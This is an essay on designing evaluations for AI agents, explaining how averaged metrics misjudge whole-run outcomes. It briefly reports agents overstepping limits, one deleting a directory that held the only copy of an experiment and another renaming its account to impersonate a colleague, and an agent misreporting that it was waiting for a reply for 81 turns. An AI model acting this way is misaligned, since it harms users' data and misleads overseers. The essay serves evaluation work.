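# When an averaged metric fails to predict how individual runs turn out, and how to design evaluations that do

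## What an averaged score reports and what happens in a single run

To test an AI system, an evaluator gives it many inputs, grades each output by a rule, and usually reports an average, such as "83% of questions correct" or "99% of actions within policy". This is a sensible summary for a system that answers separate questions, because each answer stands alone. Developers now also build agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long jobs. An agent might read a message, query a database, pay someone, and choose its next action based on what happened. The person who deploys an agent cares how the whole job ends. Whether an average is enough to judge that depends on the structure of the job and the decision the evaluator has to make.

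### The terms, on one example

A company might use an agent to handle refunds. Each session starts with a queue of twenty customer requests. For each one, the agent reads the request, checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, pays or refuses the refund, and writes to the customer. At five steps per request, a session has 100 steps.

A *step* is one action of the agent together with whatever comes back, such as the database's reply. *AgentAtlas* (2026), a paper on judging agents by more than their final score, separates steps the same way. In a conversation, a step is one turn. A *run*, which researchers also call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, here one queue, with all its steps in order. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls the attempt a "trial" and the record of it a "transcript". Repeated runs of the same task differ because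 the model's outputs vary.

The *horizon* is the length of a run, measured either in steps (100 here) or in the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Human time measures how hard a job is, not how long the machine takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though the model may run for much less time than that.

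An *averaged metric* is one number that the evaluator gets by taking a mean, or by dividing pooled counts, over steps, runs, tasks or users. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) writes the usual form as

$$S = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell(f(x), y^*(x)),$$

where $X$ is a fixed set of questions, $f(x)$ is the system's answer to question $x$, $y^*(x)$ is the reference answer, and $\ell$ scores the one against the other. Nothing in the formula links one question to the next. In a deployed agent the situation at each step depends on the situation before it, and so the same paper defines a failure as an event: the trajectory enters an unacceptable region.

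That event is a *run-level outcome*, a fact about a whole run, such as "the agent closed every request correctly" or "the agent made at least one unauthorised payment". According to Anthropic's guide, the evaluator should look for such facts in the world, not in the agent's own account. A booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the final state is not always enough. If the refund agent skips an identity check and the customer happens to be genuine, the payment table still looks correct. Anthropic's example of a refund task therefore also checks how the agent reached the final state. It requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and also that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and finished within ten turns.

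Suppose that at step 34 the agent pays the seventh customer's refund into a stranger's account and does everything else right. It has performed 99% of its steps correctly, but the company has still lost the money and has an angry customer. *AgentAtlas* calls the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error the critical step. A score averaged over steps gives that step the same weight as each of the other 99.

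### Four places where averaging happens

A published score has often been averaged more than once. For each round of averaging, the table shows two refund agents with the same average.

| Average over | Shared average | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a run | 99% of steps correct | One wrong step in every run | Ten wrong steps in one run out of ten, none in the others |
| Repeated runs of one task | 95% of requests settled | Every run leaves one request of the twenty unsettled | Nineteen runs settle everything, the twentieth settles nothing |
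| Tasks | 90% of queues completed | Completes nine kinds of queue always and the tenth never | Completes every kind nine times in ten |
| Users | 98% of requests answered correctly | Any customer may meet an error | The same 2% of customers get a wrong answer every time |

Averaging over steps discards their order and their grouping into runs. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions by agents) from the company's public interface and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently across all agents, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. If they came mostly from a few agents whose job is to send emails, almost all runs by other agents would contain none. Anthropic could not tell which is the case, because it could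 not reassemble the individual calls into sequences. The 0.8% also does not describe any particular agent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and the refund agent sends twenty of those per run. Because the figure pools all calls, deployments that make many, such as coding agents, count for more than those that make few. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

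The average loses less information when the evaluator repeats one task and grades each run pass or fail, because the share of passes directly estimates the chance that the next run passes. It still doesn't show how the runs fail, since a formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failure. With partial credit, the average also doesn't show how much scores vary between runs, as in the table's second row.

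An average over tasks doesn't show how the failures are distributed among them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times on each task, and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the settings allowed it. For each task with success rate $p$ they computed $(2p-1)^2$, which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time, and then averaged over tasks. Two agents can both have a 50% success rate, but one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest gets 1 on this measure, while one that solves every task half the time gets 0. The company could use the first agent on the kinds of refund it handles well and send the rest to staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second. This measure, called outcome consistency, was low across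 the 15 models.

A similar contrast appears in ordinary question-and-answer tests. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, describes two tasks on which a set of language models scored roughly 83% on average. One task was solving word problems about small tables, and the other was judging whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and their performance varied more between questions.

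An averaged score also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the refund agent completes 99% of domestic requests and 60% of foreign ones. On a test set where 90% of requests are domestic, it scores about 95%. At a company where half the requests are foreign, the same agent would score just under 80%. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) treats this as a question about the estimand, the quantity a score is meant to estimate. An evaluator can reweight the results to match the company's own mix, but only if the test included every kind of request the company receives.

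Averages over users combine people who behave differently. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, newer users let the agent act without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. An average over all users describes neither group. It also changes when the user population changes. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a shift in the average may not mean that anyone changed their habits.

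### The decision picks the quantity

Averages are the right metric for some decisions, such as budgeting. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 lose nothing and one loses £5,000. The mean loss is £50 a run, so a company that expects 5,000 runs should set aside about £250,000. Healthcare costs are similarly skewed, because a few patients cost far more than the rest. *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* reports wide agreement that policy makers need the mean. *Has increased clinical experience with methotrexate reduced the direct costs*, a comparison of drug treatment with surgery, uses the mean because no other summary links cost per patient to the overall budget.

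When choosing between two systems for a large volume of low-stakes, reversible work, the one with the better average is the better choice, because errors add up but no single error does much harm. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation* also accepts averages for comparing models in the laboratory, provided that the questions are representative and the behaviour is stable. The average still has to be precise enough to separate the candidates. Huang compared all 45 pairs of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, requiring a difference of at least two percentage points and a 95% interval that excluded zero. Only 5 pairs had a stable winner, 39 were too close to call, and the result for one depended on the mix of tasks.

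The mean is less useful for judging reliability. In the example above, no run lost £50, and the median run lost nothing. *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, a review of cost studies, makes the same distinction, treating the mean as useful for budgeting and the median as useful for knowing what one patient can expect. Even the typical run is too weak a standard when the customer needs every part of every job to be right. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports two scores from one round of grading on 615 questions. Its Standard score is the mean share of criteria that an answer meets, and its Complete Answer score is the share of answers that meet all of them. If each request counted as one criterion, a refund run that settled nineteen of twenty requests would score 95% on the first and zero on the second.

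How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

When the concern is harm, an evaluator needs to know whether any run goes badly. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for violations in the transcripts of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model, and severe violations were rare. Their safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. They are right to keep it separate,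 but the safety score is itself an average. A low-severity violation counts 0.25 and a high-severity one counts 1, so four low-severity violations in 100 runs and one high-severity violation in 100 runs both give 0.99. An evaluator concerned about severe violations has to count them separately. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, does this. It subtracts the expected cost of failures that have a price from the value delivered, and sets separate limits on harms that have none.

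An average can also understate a dangerous capability. Suppose the company's security team asks whether the agent could find a way round the payment limit. If it does so in one run out of fifty, it has the ability, but a 2% success rate makes that ability look negligible. An attacker can try fifty times and keep the attempt that worked. The relevant measure is therefore the best run, or the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which engineers write as pass@k. Huang found that counting a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores on τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, by 17.7 to 20.4 points over single attempts.

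Low pass rates can also have causes unrelated to ability. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reads transcripts as well as counting passes, because bugs in a test can make an agent seem weaker than it is. Anthropic describes a case where the grading was at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task, as written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

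### What to write down before looking at a score

Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should write down the run-level outcome, the horizon in use and the expected number of runs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly says that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence. It describes mean task success alone as the least informative measure, because the mean hides the trajectories, the amount of use, the dependence between failures and their severity.

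For the refund agent the record might read as follows.

- **Outcome:** at the end of the run the payment database holds exactly the refunds that the policy allows, and the agent verified each customer's identity before paying.
- **Horizon:** 100 steps, covering twenty requests, with no person watching.
- **Runs:** twenty queues each working day, or about 5,000 a year.

Anthropic's test for the first line is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a given run. "Handles refunds well" would fail this test.

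An evaluation should run as long as the longest use the company intends, because the typical length can mislead. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time the agent works before it stops) lasts around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, nearly double its length three months earlier. A test at the median length gives no evidence about those long turns, when the agent works longest without a person.

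The third line uses a small failure rate to forecast a year of runs. If one run in 1,000 ends with an unauthorised payment, the company should expect about five such runs a year. If runs fail independently, the chance of a year with none is under 1%. A test needs enough runs to detect a rate that low. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks that sample each prompt once or three times cannot estimate the probability of failure under repeated use.

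The rest of the work begins with the outcome, because every later choice depends on it. NIST (2026) starts at the same point in its draft method for testing AI systems, which was open for comment between August and October. As Pan and colleagues summarize it, the method moves from stating objectives to building evaluations for the context, then to measuring, then to questioning the evidence. Researchers at Princeton, commenting on a separate NIST draft, want the objectives to include reliability from the start, because accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

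Once the outcome is fixed, the evaluator uses the structure of the task to judge whether one wrong step spoils the run, whether the agent can repair its mistakes, and whether one cause could produce many errors at once. This step needs no data and often shows that an average cannot predict the outcome. If the average still seems usable, the evaluator checks on data whether runs with better averages end better. The evaluator then scores whole runs against the written outcome. The pass rule needs a separate justification, based on the harm the company can bear and the number of runs it expects. The evaluator should set the rule before seeing the scores of the system under test, because anyone who picks the threshold afterwards will be tempted to put it just below the system's score.

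## When scores averaged over steps determine how a run ends

An average over steps determines the expected result of a run under three conditions. The result has to be a sum of the step scores, every run has to have the same number of steps, and the scores have to come from situations that the system itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a paper on training machines to copy an expert, show that the expected total cost of a run is then

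$$J(\pi)=\bar c_1+\bar c_2+\dots+\bar c_T=T\,\bar c.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and $T$ is the number of steps. The term $\bar c_t$ is the expected cost of step $t$ when the policy itself has chosen every earlier action, and $\bar c$ is the mean of these costs over the run. The expected cost of a run is therefore the number of steps times the mean cost of a step.

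The steps don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms affect each other. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to fix each wrong step by the refund agent, and the agent gets 1% of its 100 steps wrong on average. The company should expect three minutes of repair work per run, or 250 hours over 5,000 runs. This forecast is the same whether the errors are scattered or come in bursts.

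Whether errors are independent affects how much runs vary. If they are, the number of wrong steps in a run has a variance of about 1. If instead one run in 100 gets every step wrong and the others get none wrong, the mean is the same but the variance is about 99. The company's annual budget would be much the same in both cases, but a clerk's worst afternoon would be far worse in the second.

The condition about length is easy to overlook, and errors often make runs longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Suppose nine runs take 20 steps each with no errors, and the tenth run takes 80 steps, 40 of them wrong. The mean of the ten error rates is 5% and the mean length is 26 steps, so multiplying the two predicts 1.3 wrong steps per run, when the actual mean is 4. Dividing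 the 40 wrong steps by all 260 steps gives an error rate that predicts the right total for these runs, but it doesn't show what would happen at another length.

### One failed step is enough to spoil the run

For many outcomes the step scores don't add up, as with the refund agent's single payment to a stranger.

Suppose again that 1% of steps fail, and that a test consists of 100 runs of 100 steps, so 100 of the 10,000 steps fail. If all 100 failures are in one run, only 1% of runs fail, but if each run contains exactly one, every run fails. The step average is 99% in both cases.

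The general bounds follow from counting. Let $p$ be the average failure rate per step and $K$ the number of failed steps in a run, so that the mean of $K$ is $Tp$. A failed run contains at least one failed step, so there can't be more failed runs than failed steps. It contains at most $T$ of them, so there must be at least one failed run for every $T$ failed steps. Dividing by the number of runs gives

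$$p \;\le\; P(K\ge 1)\;\le\; \min(1,\,Tp).$$

The right-hand side is called the union bound. A real agent could be at either bound. An agent that logs in to the wrong system in one run out of 100, and then gets every step of that run wrong, is at the lower bound. An agent that always mishandles foreign currency, and gets exactly one foreign order in every queue, is at the upper bound.

Independent failures fall in between. If each step fails with probability $p$ regardless of what happened earlier, a run of $T$ steps stays clean with probability $(1-p)^T$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that this probability is at most $e^{-pT}$. For $p=1\%$ and $T=100$, 37% of runs are clean and 63% fail. Wang and colleagues note that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a clean run drops below one half at 69 steps.

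The table shows the share of runs of 100 steps that contain at least one failure.

| Failure rate per step | All failures in the same runs | Independent failures | Failures spread as evenly as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | just under 1% | 1% |

At low failure rates, the run failure rate calculated by assuming independence is almost the same as the upper bound, so it isn't a middle estimate. The true rate could be nearly 100 times lower if failures cluster, but is barely higher if they are spread evenly.

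The share of failed runs equals $Tp$ divided by the mean number of failed steps in a failed run, so reporting that mean alongside the step average removes the uncertainty. The mean is 100 at the lower bound, 1 at the upper bound and about 1.6 under independence. An evaluator could calculate both averages from the same graded steps.

#### How strongly failures cluster

Failures cluster for two reasons. Some runs are harder than others, for example because the order database is down all afternoon. One error can also cause the next, as when the agent writes a wrong customer number in its notes and keeps using it.

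*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors cluster, using human-verified labels on each step of agent runs. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

For a rough calculation from these numbers, suppose that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. The software agents would then get about 4.8% of their steps wrong in the long run. If errors were independent at that rate, about 75% of runs of the average length, 28 steps, would contain at least one. With the measured clustering, the figure is about 57% if the first step is treated as following a correct one, because each step then has a 3.0% chance of error until the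 first error occurs.

This is why Wang and colleagues write the chance of surviving $N$ steps in terms of the hazard, $\lambda_t$, which is the probability that the first failure occurs at step $t$ given that none has occurred before:

$$S_N=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t).$$

The formula holds with or without independence. An evaluator who wants to know how many runs will stay clean should estimate the hazard from runs that are still clean, and leave out any error that follows an earlier one.

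The calculation works whichever of the two causes produced the clustering, but the cause matters for fixing the agent. If one error raises the chance of another, catching the first one early can prevent later ones. If hard tasks cause the clustering, it may not. Rahman and colleagues say that a wrong step makes the next one more likely to be wrong, but their data are observational. Wang and colleagues warn that task difficulty may explain part of such associations. They put more weight on an experiment in which inserting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy, and on a comparison of repeated runs of the same model on the same task.

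In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, which makes tools for programming interfaces, tested the independence assumption on larger units, subtasks such as renewing an expired login. They gave 19 models the subtasks separately, then in chains of up to 20 in one simulated system. Multiplying each model's success rates on the separate subtasks predicts that 41% of the 20-subtask chains should succeed, but 74% did. For chains of two subtasks, the prediction was almost exact.

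Clustering is probably part of the reason, since a model that handles the early part of a system tends to handle the later parts. But the 33-point gap overstates its effect. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on, so some failures in the middle of a chain don't count. The 74% figure also leaves out two groups of chains that contain nearly all the cases no model passed. With every 20-subtask chain included, the success rate was 61%.

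Positively correlated failures usually make a clean run more likely than independent failures would, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite in its appendix. It starts from the correct premise that correlation raises the variance of the number of failures. But the variance rises because failures are concentrated in a few runs, which usually leaves more runs with none. If one run in 100 fails at every step and the rest are perfect, 99% of runs are clean, while the paper's formula would put the figure below $e^{-50}$.

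Knowing how failures correlate between pairs of steps isn't enough by itself either, so the evaluator has to count the clean runs. For example, an agent that fails at exactly one step in nearly every run and at every step in the rest has positively correlated failures but no clean runs.

### Failures that last and gains that multiply

So far a failed step has counted the same wherever it occurred in the run. When the agent can't undo a failure, an early one does more damage than a late one because it affects more of the run. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. Across all the runs they audited, they found 65 unsafe actions and judged 75% of them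 irreversible.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much a run's survival depends on repair. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it repairs a contaminated run with probability 25% per step, about 60% survive. Clean runs become contaminated at the same rate in both cases. The parameters are illustrative, so the result supports measuring recovery but does not estimate it.

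#### Ergodicity

The general name for the property at stake is *ergodicity*. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) distinguishes two averages of a quantity $x$. The ensemble average takes many runs at one moment, and the time average follows one run over many moments:

$$\langle x\rangle=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i(t),\qquad \bar{x}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_i(t).$$

A process is ergodic for that quantity if the two averages agree as $N$ and $T$ become large. An average over many runs then also describes what happens over one long run.

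Suppose a company tests two refund agents in runs of 100 steps. The first loses its connection to the payment database at random in 1% of steps and reconnects at the next step. The second has a 0.02% chance of losing its connection at each step and never reconnects. In the test, both are disconnected for about 1% of steps on average. In runs of 10,000 steps, the first is still disconnected 1% of the time, but 86% of the second agent's runs end without a connection.

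#### Peters's gamble

The best-known example of a gap between the two averages comes from the physicist Ole Peters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper on the limits of learning from past data, also uses it. A player stakes some money and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Each heads multiplies the money by 1.5, and each tails multiplies it by 0.6.

The mean factor is $\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$, so the average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, leave a player with $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ of the stake. After two rounds, one player in four has 2.25 times the stake, two have 0.9 and one has 0.36. The mean is about 1.10, but three of the four have lost money. Over a long sequence heads and tails come up about equally often, so a player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, a factor of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$.

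After 100 rounds the mean is $1.05^{100}$, about 131 times the stake, and the median is $0.9^{50}$, about 0.005 of it. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and about 14% of players get them. More than half of the mean comes from players with 71 heads or more, who are about one in 60,000. A simulation of 1,000 players would probably include none of them, and its average would fall far short of 131. So in this gamble the mean is a poor forecast for one player and is also hard to estimate.

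The mean matters to someone who pools the results, as the company does when it budgets for a year of refund runs. It doesn't matter to a customer whose money went to a stranger, because successful refunds to other customers don't make up for that loss.

In this gamble, a simple fix is to average the changes in the logarithm of wealth. These changes add up from round to round, so their average does describe one player's path. *Why machines will still not rule the world* warns against expecting such a fix for real complex systems.

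#### The economists' reply

Peters draws a much larger conclusion from such examples, arguing in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) that economic theory wrongly assumes ergodicity. His 2014 paper with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, proposes that people optimise what happens to their wealth over time, and that this removes much of the need for utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk.

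Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions from highest to lowest $\sum_j p_j U(x_j)$, where $U(x_j)$ is the subjective value of outcome $x_j$ and $p_j$ is its probability. It can apply to a choice that one person makes once. It assumes nothing about any process over time, so it can't assume that the process is ergodic. They add that economists who do study growth over time usually don't need the assumption either.

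They also argue against using the growth rate as a standard for decisions. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides the person's wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by $10^{-200{,}000}$, so it ends at $10 million with a probability above 0.999. Virtually everyone would choose the second process, even though its average growth rate is far worse because the logarithm of the rare factor is such a large negative number.

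A later critique, *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, concludes that Peters's programme is the older idea of maximising growth with a new justification.

Doctor and colleagues are right about expected utility, but their criticism doesn't change the arithmetic of the gamble. Their counterexample shows evaluation designers that replacing the mean with a different average, such as a growth rate, can mislead just as badly. It is safer to look at the distribution of final results and count how many are acceptable.

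### Harm that no single step contains

A run can fail even when no step in it fails. Suppose the refund agent serves two customers. It first verifies one customer's identity and then pays one customer. Each step is fine by itself, whichever customer it concerns, but the run fails if the agent verifies one customer and pays the other.

Now let a grader give each step any number it likes, without seeing the other step, and let the run pass if the numbers add up to at least some threshold $c$. Write $v_A$ and $v_B$ for the scores for verifying Ann and Ben, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the scores for paying them. The rule works only if

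$$v_A+w_A\ge c,\quad v_B+w_B\ge c,\quad v_A+w_B<c,\quad v_B+w_A<c.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $v_A+v_B+w_A+w_B\ge 2c$, and adding the last two gives $v_A+v_B+w_A+w_B<2c$. These contradict each other, so no choice of scores and threshold lets a sum or an average separate the good runs from the bad ones.

Other ways of combining the scores also fail if the grader only marks each step as allowed or not, as compliance checks usually do. All four steps are allowed, so every run produces the same list of scores, and a minimum, a product or a trained classifier must give every run the same result. To avoid this, the scores have to carry more information, for instance a different number for every possible step. A rule could then recover the run from its scores, but it would in effect be judging the whole run.

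A grader that sees the run's history can mark paying Ben as a wrong step because the agent verified Ann. But one failed step among 100 still leaves a step average of 99%, so the evaluation needs a rule under which one failed step is enough to fail the run.

Limits on totals work the same way. Suppose the agent may refund at most 100 per customer but makes ten payments of 100 to one customer. Each payment passes a check on its size, and only a check that keeps a running total would stop the second payment.

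Wang and colleagues describe a released run in a simulated software company that combines several such problems. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They say that no single step is a familiar model error, though a permissions check could have flagged the renaming on its own, since it was outside the task. The waiting is a clearer example of a failure that scoring individual steps can miss, because waiting for a reply is reasonable at any given turn, but a run that spends 81 turns doing so has failed.

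Measures of success have the same problem as measures of safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that strong results on subtasks don't reliably carry over to whole tasks.

### Scores from recorded situations

An evaluator can also score a system without letting it act, by showing it recorded situations, often from an expert's work, and checking whether it would choose what the expert chose. This is called an *open-loop* test. In a *closed-loop* test, the system acts and has to deal with the results. The open-loop test costs less to run and is easier to repeat, but it breaks the condition that the system reaches the scored situations through its own actions.

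The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from treating this as an ordinary prediction problem can grow with the square of the run's length. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restate the result, let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate in the situations the expert reached, and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Then

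$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. If errors simply added up, the extra cost would be about $T\epsilon$.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. The error takes the system somewhere the expert never went, so the recordings don't show what to do there. In the worst case the system never recovers and gets all $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end wrong. If $\epsilon T$ is small, the first error is about equally likely at every step, so when one occurs, it ruins half the run on average. The probability of an error during the run is about $T\epsilon$, so the expected number of wrong steps is about $T\epsilon\times T/2$.

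With an error rate of 0.1%, the recorded test suggests an average of 0.1 wrong steps in a 100-step run, but a system that never recovers from an error averages about 4.9. At 200 steps, the test's estimate doubles to 0.2, while the system's average nearly quadruples to about 18.8.

The system doesn't even have to be lost for good. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous one. The tester always supplies the correct previous item, and the system errs with probability $\epsilon$. In use it has to build on its own previous output, so it stays wrong after one error until a second error happens to put it right. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is

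$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

For $\epsilon=1\%$ and $T=100$ this comes to about 29 mistakes, against the one that the test would predict.

#### When the cost falls back to a straight line

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$. So moving to a closed-loop test is not enough when the job contains irreversible steps.

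In Rahman and colleagues' data, recovery rates differ widely between settings. Coding agents that had made a first mistake still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message showed that something was wrong. Agents operating a computer recovered in 19% of such runs, although they noticed their mistakes more often. Their environment gave them less feedback on whether a fix had worked. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about applying a recovery rate from coding to other work.

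Later research has narrowed the claim that the gap to the expert grows with the square of the run's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no training method can avoid this growth without further assumptions, even if the learner can question the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training on recordings with a suitable loss function makes the growth linear if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy for all steps instead of a separate one for each. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with the length of the run when they scaled rewards to a fixed total.

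These results concern how much data a learner needs, so they don't help an evaluator who has only an error rate on recorded situations. Foster and colleagues confirm that the quadratic bound on the loss over a run, given that error rate, is tight in general, even in a problem with three states, though their experiments show that the worst case needn't happen. An evaluator can use the bound to work out how wrong an open-loop score could be, but needs a closed-loop test to measure how wrong it is.

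### A checklist, with the direction of the error

An evaluator can answer these questions from a description of the task, before collecting any data.

- Does the result add up over steps? If one failure spoils the run, the share of good steps is never lower than the share of good runs and is usually much higher, so the average is too optimistic. Multiplying the step scores together, as if failures were independent, tends to be too pessimistic because failures cluster. It is too optimistic if failures are spread evenly across runs.
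- Are the runs in use as long as the runs in the test, and does trouble make them longer? A short test is too optimistic about long runs whenever failures accumulate. Averaging error rates run by run also understates the total number of errors if the bad runs are the long ones.
- Can the agent undo its mistakes, and do gains or losses multiply? The mean is too optimistic about a typical run if a few runs win hugely, as in Peters's gamble. It is too pessimistic about a typical run if a few runs lose hugely, and it still doesn't show how bad those few are.
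- Could a series of allowed steps do harm? Scores given to steps in isolation miss it, so the average is too optimistic about safety. They can also err the other way and flag a deletion that the user asked for three steps earlier.
- Did the system itself reach the situations on which the evaluator scored it? If not, the average is usually too optimistic, and the true number of errors can be larger by a factor on the order of the number of steps. It can be too pessimistic if the recordings contain messes that this system would never have got into.

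## When results pooled over runs and tasks describe a single run

An evaluator can avoid the problems of step averages by letting the agent act on its own and grading whole runs. If 90% of the runs succeed, 90% is a fair estimate of the chance that another run drawn at random from the same mix of tasks and conditions will succeed. But users rarely face a random draw, since a customer has one particular request and a company may repeat the same job every day. One bad run may also do more harm than all the others together.

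### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose the two refund agents from earlier, which each complete 90% of queues, face ten equally common kinds of queue. The *uniform* agent completes each kind nine times out of ten, while the *specialist* always completes nine kinds and never completes the tenth.

Now pick one kind at random and run it eight times. The uniform agent succeeds all eight times with probability $0.9^8$, or 0.43. The specialist does so with probability 0.90, because it fails only if the pick was the tenth kind. In general, if an agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its attempts at the same task are independent, then the chance that $k$ attempts at a randomly chosen task all succeed is

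$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\,k},\qquad\text{which lies between } \bar p^{\,k}\text{ and }\bar p,$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $\bar p$ is the average success rate. The uniform agent is at the lower limit and the specialist is at the upper one.

The better agent depends on the user:

- A company that can recognise the tenth kind should choose the specialist and leave that kind to its staff.
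- A company that receives only the tenth kind needs the uniform agent, because the specialist is useless to it.
- Someone who checks the result and can safely rerun a failed job is also better off with the uniform agent, which succeeds within two attempts 99% of the time. Rerunning the specialist never helps.
- A company that draws a new kind at random for every run will see no difference. Eight such runs all succeed with probability 0.43 for either agent.

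Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software bugs. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. If it had the same chance on every bug, five attempts would all succeed on about 0.5% of bugs, and at least one would succeed on 88%. The measured figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. The agent could therefore usually fix some bugs and almost never fix others, with many in between.

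How systems rank can depend on whether we measure success per attempt or success on every attempt at a task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 attempts by each model at each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth in success per attempt, at 58.31%, but second in the estimated chance that all 20 attempts at a task succeed, at 46.89%. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts was only 17.60%.

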